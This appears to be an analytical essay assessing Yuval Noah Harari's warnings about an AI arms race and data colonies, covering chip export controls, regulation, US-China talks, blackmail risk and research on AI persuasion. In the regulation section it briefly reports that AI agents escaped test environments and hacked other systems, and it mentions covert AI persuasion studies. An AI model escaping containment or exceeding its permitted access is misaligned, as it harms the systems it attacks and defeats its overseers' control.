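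Transformer also argues that the story gets China wrong. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only as something to explore, and the government has not gathered the country's compute into a single project. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, which many countries can benefit from at once.

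Telling Americans that China is racing makes them less confident that it would show restraint, and telling them that the winner takes all changes the 3 in the payoff table to a 5. Both claims could make a race more likely even if they were false at first. When the Trump administration published its AI plan during a conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

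This is a good argument against careless talk of a race, but it does not show that there is no race, because a company can profit from a true claim. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer points out that their companies invest far less than American ones, but that is weak evidence about what they want, because export controls limit the chips they can buy. A milder version of the same criticism applies to Harari. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that people who declare an arms race usually want something, such as more spending or measures to reduce risk. Harari wanted to reduce risk, but he used the same language as people who wanted more spending.

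### Chips, copying and the Chinese lag

The US government now officially calls the AI rivalry a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Asia Times, begins: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan compares this with the space race and says that America and its allies must win.

The main American tool against China is export controls, which limit what companies may sell abroad. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though its policy has sometimes changed direction. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for chip exports almost worldwide, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

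The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and addresses a gap in the older ones that let Chinese companies rent time on American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Using the arms embargo list for computer chips is close to what Harari meant by an arms race without weapons.

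Washington also accuses China of copying. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were carrying out "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. An American official quoted in Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

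The best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by some months. The real gap is probably larger, since the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models. The gap may also widen. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

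Harari's remark about the lack of a third player still holds for frontier models, the most capable at any given time. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes trends that could bring more competitors into the race, including governments' efforts to build AI under their own control. For now, most countries depend on American or Chinese models.

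### Regulation during the race

Arguments about an AI race have been an obstacle to regulation in the United States. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons. The Action Plan (AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) calls for freeing companies from "red tape" to maintain American leadership, and asks federal agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome rules. But it also supports research into how AI models work and how to control them, as well as tests for national security risks. Arguments about a race therefore seem compatible with safety work, as long as that work doesn't slow anyone down.

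In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and one would also let it limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Harari would be wrong if Congress passed that one and the government used it. The government already showed that it can stop a leading company when it made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for a few weeks in June.

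The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research protects the companies.

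So Harari was too pessimistic if he meant that a race rules out all regulation, since Europe has regulated AI. But regulation is easier for Europe because it is not among the leaders in AI and gives up less by being strict. Its rules do affect the leading American companies, which want European customers. The rules have much less effect on a model that a company or an army uses only outside Europe.

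Companies face the same problem as countries. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. This looks like race logic, since a company that stops alone lets its competitors go ahead. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So a leading company can slow down without being forced to. But smaller-scale research continues, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic gives up little by such a pause, so the pause is weak evidence of what it would do if restraint meant losing its lead.

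### Talks between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

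In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But more than a week later neither side had explained how it would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The promise is too vague to verify, because a human who has two seconds to approve a target would also count as "involved".

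Bessent spoke the day after the new chip rule took effect. His department had helped write that rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The two governments evidently can negotiate about AI while they race, which one would not expect from Harari's bleaker statements. But so far the talks have not limited what either side builds.

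Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, were Harari's clearest example of the logic of an arms race. Ren's only answer in the debate was that he was no military expert, and that if everyone could make weapons, the weapons would be no more than sticks. Scharre better explains the pressure to use autonomous weapons. Machines react faster than people, so an army that leaves decisions to people may lose to one that does not, even if the machines make worse decisions. Stock exchanges have a similar problem with automated trading, but a regulator can halt the market when prices move too fast, which no regulator can do in a war.

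Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on inhumane weapons. By the end of 2025 they had agreed on eleven guiding principles but no binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. The General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for a resolution on further talks, but its votes cannot bind the countries that build the weapons. Scharre told Rodriguez that he considered a total ban unrealistic and preferred "circuit breakers" like those on stock exchanges.

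Conventional arms control may suit general-purpose AI even less well. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write software for a bank or plan an attack on one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that conventional arms control fits AGI badly and offers, among other alternatives, an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

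### Evidence that could decide the question

The best evidence against Harari would be a limit that the United States and China both accept, that inspectors can verify and that holds for years. It would have to cover something that at least one side expects to gain from, such as training models above a certain size, because giving up something neither side wants is easy. It would also have to survive a moment when one country could get ahead by cheating. The main problem was probably distrust if such a limit held with little inspection, or the temptation to cheat if it held only because cheats were caught and punished.

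Harari's view would gain support if governments kept abandoning rules they had thought necessary, citing a rival's progress. The Commission's investigations may be an early case, since the American government could press Europe to drop them. A state project that gathered most of China's best chips to build AGI would be strong evidence against Transformer's account of the country's aims. If China got plenty of chips and still used them mainly for factories and hospitals, that account would look right.

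## Can data turn a country into a colony?

Most countries cannot compete in an AI race, and Harari's warning about data colonies is addressed to them. At Davos he described three ways they might lose their independence, without distinguishing between them. Automated factories could move back to rich countries, a foreign power could gather secrets about a country's leaders, or somebody could learn to hack its whole population.

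Only the last two depend on data about people. If robots in California took the work of Mexican car workers, Mexico would be poorer even if nobody had a file on its president.

### Two meanings of data colonialism

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, had already given "data colonialism" another meaning in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies treat human life the way colonisers treated land, as a raw material there for the taking. Apps and sensors record what people do, and the companies that own them profit from the data. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquistadors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it.

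On this view, companies colonise a teenager in Ohio as much as one in Nairobi, and no state has to take part. Harari uses "colony" to mean a country controlled by a foreign power. He came closer to the first view in his Atlantic essay, where he compared people who produce data to cows bred for milk and predicted that data would eclipse land and machinery as the most important asset.

Couldry and Mejias are right that companies collect enormous amounts of data on terms few users understand. But "colonialism" is a strong word for this, since users get something they want in return and can usually leave. Harari's claim is easier to prove wrong because it predicts something observable. A company's data makes a country a colony in his sense only if another state obtains the data and uses it to make that country obey.

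### Factories in Mexico

Mexico has not gone bankrupt, and its exports reached a record of about $665 billion in 2025, nearly 8% more than in 2024. Its exports of cars and light trucks fell about 3%, to some 3.4 million, but the American tariffs that began in April 2025 are a likelier cause than robots. Much of the overall growth came from computers, including servers for American AI data centres, so AI has so far brought Mexico factory work.

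Mexican clothing makers are doing worse, mainly because of cheap Asian labour. In December 2024 the government raised tariffs on imported clothes to 35%. Robots are still bad at sewing because cloth bends and slips. Two months before Harari's speech, Adidas announced that it would close its highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia.

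Harari is right, though, that robots in rich countries can take jobs from poorer ones. Marius Faber found in *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) that between 1990 and 2015, American robots reduced employment in the Mexican regions most exposed to competition from them. However, Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb found that Spanish firms that adopted robots then imported more from poorer countries, perhaps because the robots made them more productive and they needed more parts. Harari gave no date for his prediction, so cheaper and more dexterous robots could still prove it right.

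### Files on politicians, judges and journalists

States were collecting such files before Harari spoke. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records of background checks on 21.5 million people. The forms for these checks cover debts, drug use and foreign contacts. In September 2020, newspapers reported on a leaked database from Zhenhua Data, a company in Shenzhen, with entries on about 2.4 million people around the world. The Indian Express found politicians, judges and journalists in it, the three professions Harari had named eight months earlier. But most of the material came from public sources such as social media, so it revealed few of the affairs and corrupt deals he had in mind.

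The known uses of stolen data look like ordinary espionage. Foreign Policy reported in December 2020 that Chinese intelligence had used such data to identify CIA officers in Africa and Europe. This hurt the CIA, but it did not give China control of any country.

An American case is a better test because it lasted for decades. In February 2020 the Washington Post revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and had rigged the machines so the agencies could read the messages. Knowing other governments' secrets helped the United States in negotiations and wars, but it fell far short of running their countries. Iran was a customer, yet its revolutionaries overthrew an American ally in 1979 and held American diplomats hostage.

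Blackmail could close that gap. Harari told his audience to "just ask Jeff Bezos" about surveillance, and warned them not to open a suspicious WhatsApp message from "some Prince". The day before, two United Nations experts had said that someone had probably hacked Bezos's phone in 2018 through a message from the Saudi crown prince's account. Saudi Arabia denied this. But blackmail can fail. When the publisher of the National Enquirer threatened to print intimate photographs of Bezos in 2019, he published the threats.

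Few judges would be in a position to be so brave, but blackmail also gets riskier with every victim. Suppose each person whom a foreign power blackmails has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If it blackmails five judges on a constitutional court, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 50 members of parliament, it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Computers can compile a million files as easily as fifty, but they do not make it easier to keep the victims quiet. Harari's scenario is therefore more plausible for a small court than for a whole political class.

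The United States has nevertheless treated the danger as real. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, it cited the fear that China could use data on some 170 million American users to "build dossiers of personal information for blackmail". This is almost exactly what Harari meant by a data colony, with the United States as the possible victim. In January 2026 ByteDance gave up majority control of TikTok's American business to a group of mostly American investors and kept just under 20%.

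The US government never publicly showed that China had used TikTok's data in this way, though ByteDance admitted in 2022 that employees had looked up journalists' data to find out who was leaking to them. A country that can block a foreign app is not yet a colony of the app's owner, and countries without America's power have done so. India banned TikTok in 2020, and Nepal, a small, poor country, blocked it for nine months from November 2023.

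*Day Four at Davos* (2020), a commentary from the Canadian bank RBC, objected that Harari assumed a few companies would dominate the whole world, even though Europe had already taken its own approach to data. This is a fair point about law, but Europe still depends on American companies, whose servers often hold its data. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's approval.

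### Reading emotions

Harari expressed "hacking humans" as a formula, B × C × D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. He gave no units, so nobody can calculate anything with it. But the multiplication implies that if any factor is zero, the result is too. By this formula, a government with all the data and computers in the world could hack nobody if it knew no biology.

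The weak point of Harari's main example, the North Korean bracelet, is its biology. The bracelet is supposed to measure blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity, and in the Atlantic essay Harari specifies activity in the amygdala. No wristband can measure that, because the amygdala lies deep inside the brain. In the Current Affairs article, Narayanan objected that even good measurements would not reveal emotions without context, because an old enemy, a new lover or a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster. She cited the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that facial movements have no fixed emotional meaning either. Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues pooled 202 studies in 2018 and found no bodily pattern that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another.

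Harari's most likely reply is one he gave in his debate with Ren. According to the transcript Huawei published, he said that nobody can predict a person perfectly, but that hackers "just have to do it better than me". People do know themselves badly in some respects. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found in 2015 that a computer model using people's Facebook likes predicted a few facts about their lives, such as drug use, better than personality questionnaires those people had filled in.

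This is a good reply where people judge themselves poorly, as with habits or political leanings, but it does not work for the bracelet. A man who claps for a leader he hates knows that he is angry, so the bracelet has to detect anger accurately in absolute terms.

Even an accurate bracelet would mostly catch the wrong people. Suppose 1% of 26 million North Koreans are angry during a speech, and the bracelet judges 90% of people correctly, whether they are angry or not. It would flag 234,000 of the 260,000 angry people, but also 2,574,000 of the 25,740,000 who are not, so only about 8% of the people it flagged would be angry.

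A dictator might not care, because people will be afraid as long as they believe the bracelet works. Harari gave an example of a surveillance system acting on an error. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer wrote "Good morning" on Facebook beside a picture of a bulldozer. Translation software rendered it as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him before they discovered the mistake.

Harari was right that technology would help dictators watch everyone, but they mainly watch behaviour and manage without reading emotions. In 2019, Human Rights Watch analysed a police app from the Chinese region of Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. A North Korean phone that the BBC examined in 2025 secretly took a screenshot every five minutes.

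A foreign power has a harder job, since it cannot send people in another country to a prison camp. It has to persuade them.

### Changing minds

Harari warned in 2018 that democracy would become an "emotional puppet show" once somebody could manipulate the human heart reliably, cheaply and at scale. AI has made persuasion cheap. The best evidence on how well it works is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions on British policy 4.6 points further, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a control group, AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

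The AI persuaded people by writing more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied almost at once with 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over debaters they had coached disappeared. The AI was more persuasive when it made more factual claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. None of this took biological data, so the B in Harari's formula was zero. If this still counts as hacking humans, the formula is wrong; otherwise, he needs other evidence that hacking works.

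The effects also faded. AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, but only 1.9 points of that remained five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations had both vanished by then.

Those volunteers had agreed to talk about politics for a quarter of an hour. A foreign power would more likely have to slip its views into conversations about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this approach on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Their views moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for another group after a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots cannot force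 users into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to them probably overstate the danger. A persistent manipulator might do better over several years, or on subjects that people ask about more often.

Personal data has made AI models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Some models received a person's starting opinion and reasons, and some were also trained on facts such as age and party. Personalization made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. Argyle (2025) also found that microtargeted messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one.

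But these experiments used people's age and party, while the files Harari described would hold their medical and sexual history. No ethics committee would let researchers test such files, so the experiments are stronger evidence against the power of ordinary microtargeting than against his warning.

A small study gives his side some support. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing headsets that measured their heart rate and pupils. When the chatbot secretly received these signals, people rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across the whole study, opinions shifted toward the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% without. But only the chatbot that received the signals was told to work out the person's state and adapt its tone, so these instructions may explain some or all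 of the difference. Wei and colleagues also do not claim that the chatbot read emotions accurately.

People may also fail to notice AI's influence. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of participants followed the advice of Anthropic's model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decisions. The failure to notice is more worrying than the 86%, because following good advice is sensible, but people cannot guard against an influence they don't know about.

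In the debate with Ren, Harari suggested an "anti-virus for the mind" that warns people when someone is trying to manipulate them. Something similar worked in an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Before chatting, people saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues, by at least two points on each. A hostile government would not supply such a card, so someone else would have to detect the manipulation.

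There is little evidence outside experiments that AI has swayed whole countries. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use superhumanly persuasive AI, yet nobody has shown it working in real-world use. This absence of evidence is less telling than it sounds, because successful covert influence would be hard to detect. But it fits with how quickly the effects of persuasion fade and how hard it is to get people's attention.

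### Dependence on chips and models

The companies that run chatbots already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power because they decide which positions their models promote. Harari made a similar point in 2026 when he said that "AI immigrants" would be loyal to America or China. A country can depend on foreigners for AI even if they hold no secrets about its politicians.

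The supply of computing power for AI is very concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the sample covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. Oxford researchers found that year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, while more than 150 had none. American and Chinese companies ran over 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

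The American government used this position on Friday, 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had released both that Tuesday, Fable widely and the more powerful Mythos to a limited group. It took them offline for everyone, including Americans, perhaps because it could not easily check every user's nationality. The company said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process, and that the order did not specify the security concern.

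*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards. Access returned on 1 July, but the government had still not explained its actions, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

Little harm followed, because people had used Fable for only three days. But a foreign hospital or tax office that had relied on such a model for years would have lost it overnight, with no say in the decision and no court in its own country to appeal to. Washington could use the same power to make a country obey, though it wasn't trying to do that in this case.

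Losing digital services can already hurt individuals. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, told Le Monde in 2025 that American sanctions had led companies such as Amazon and PayPal to close his accounts, although he lives and works in Europe. The United States imposed the sanctions in response to the court's case against Israeli leaders. Harari feared this kind of foreign pressure on judges, but the United States didn't need a secret file on Guillou to apply it.

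A country can avoid some of this dependence by using the best Chinese models, which are not far behind the American ones. Anyone can download them and keep running them whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But running them takes chips, so a country without any must buy them or rent time on someone else's. Having two rival suppliers lets a country bargain, though one with neither chips nor money has little to offer.

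### When dependence becomes control

Colonial control would mean that a foreign power can make a country act against its own interests because refusing would do the country more harm. Dependence alone is not enough. The United States relies on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that make the most advanced chips, and on Taiwan for most of the chips themselves, but it is not a colony, since it has plenty to withhold in return.

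Canada came close to meeting the first condition in June 2025. Donald Trump broke off trade talks over its tax on large technology companies, and two days later Canada dropped the tax. But he was threatening Canada's access to American customers, a kind of pressure much older than AI. The evidence for Harari's claim would be a government changing a law or a vote in the United Nations because someone threatened to cut off its chips, cloud services or models. If that happened repeatedly, and in matters unrelated to technology, it would be fair to call the country a colony.

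Governments could test the second condition by running hospitals, banks and ministries without foreign AI for a week and recording the disruption. If a downloaded model on local machines did most of the work, these services would have little to fear from a threat to cut them off. Governments would need to repeat the test as the services came to rely more on AI.

Control through secret files is much harder to rule out, because blackmail works only while it stays hidden. Crypto AG's customers learned who owned the company some fifty years after the CIA bought it. If a foreign power blackmails a country's judges in 2040, historians may not find out until the 2090s.
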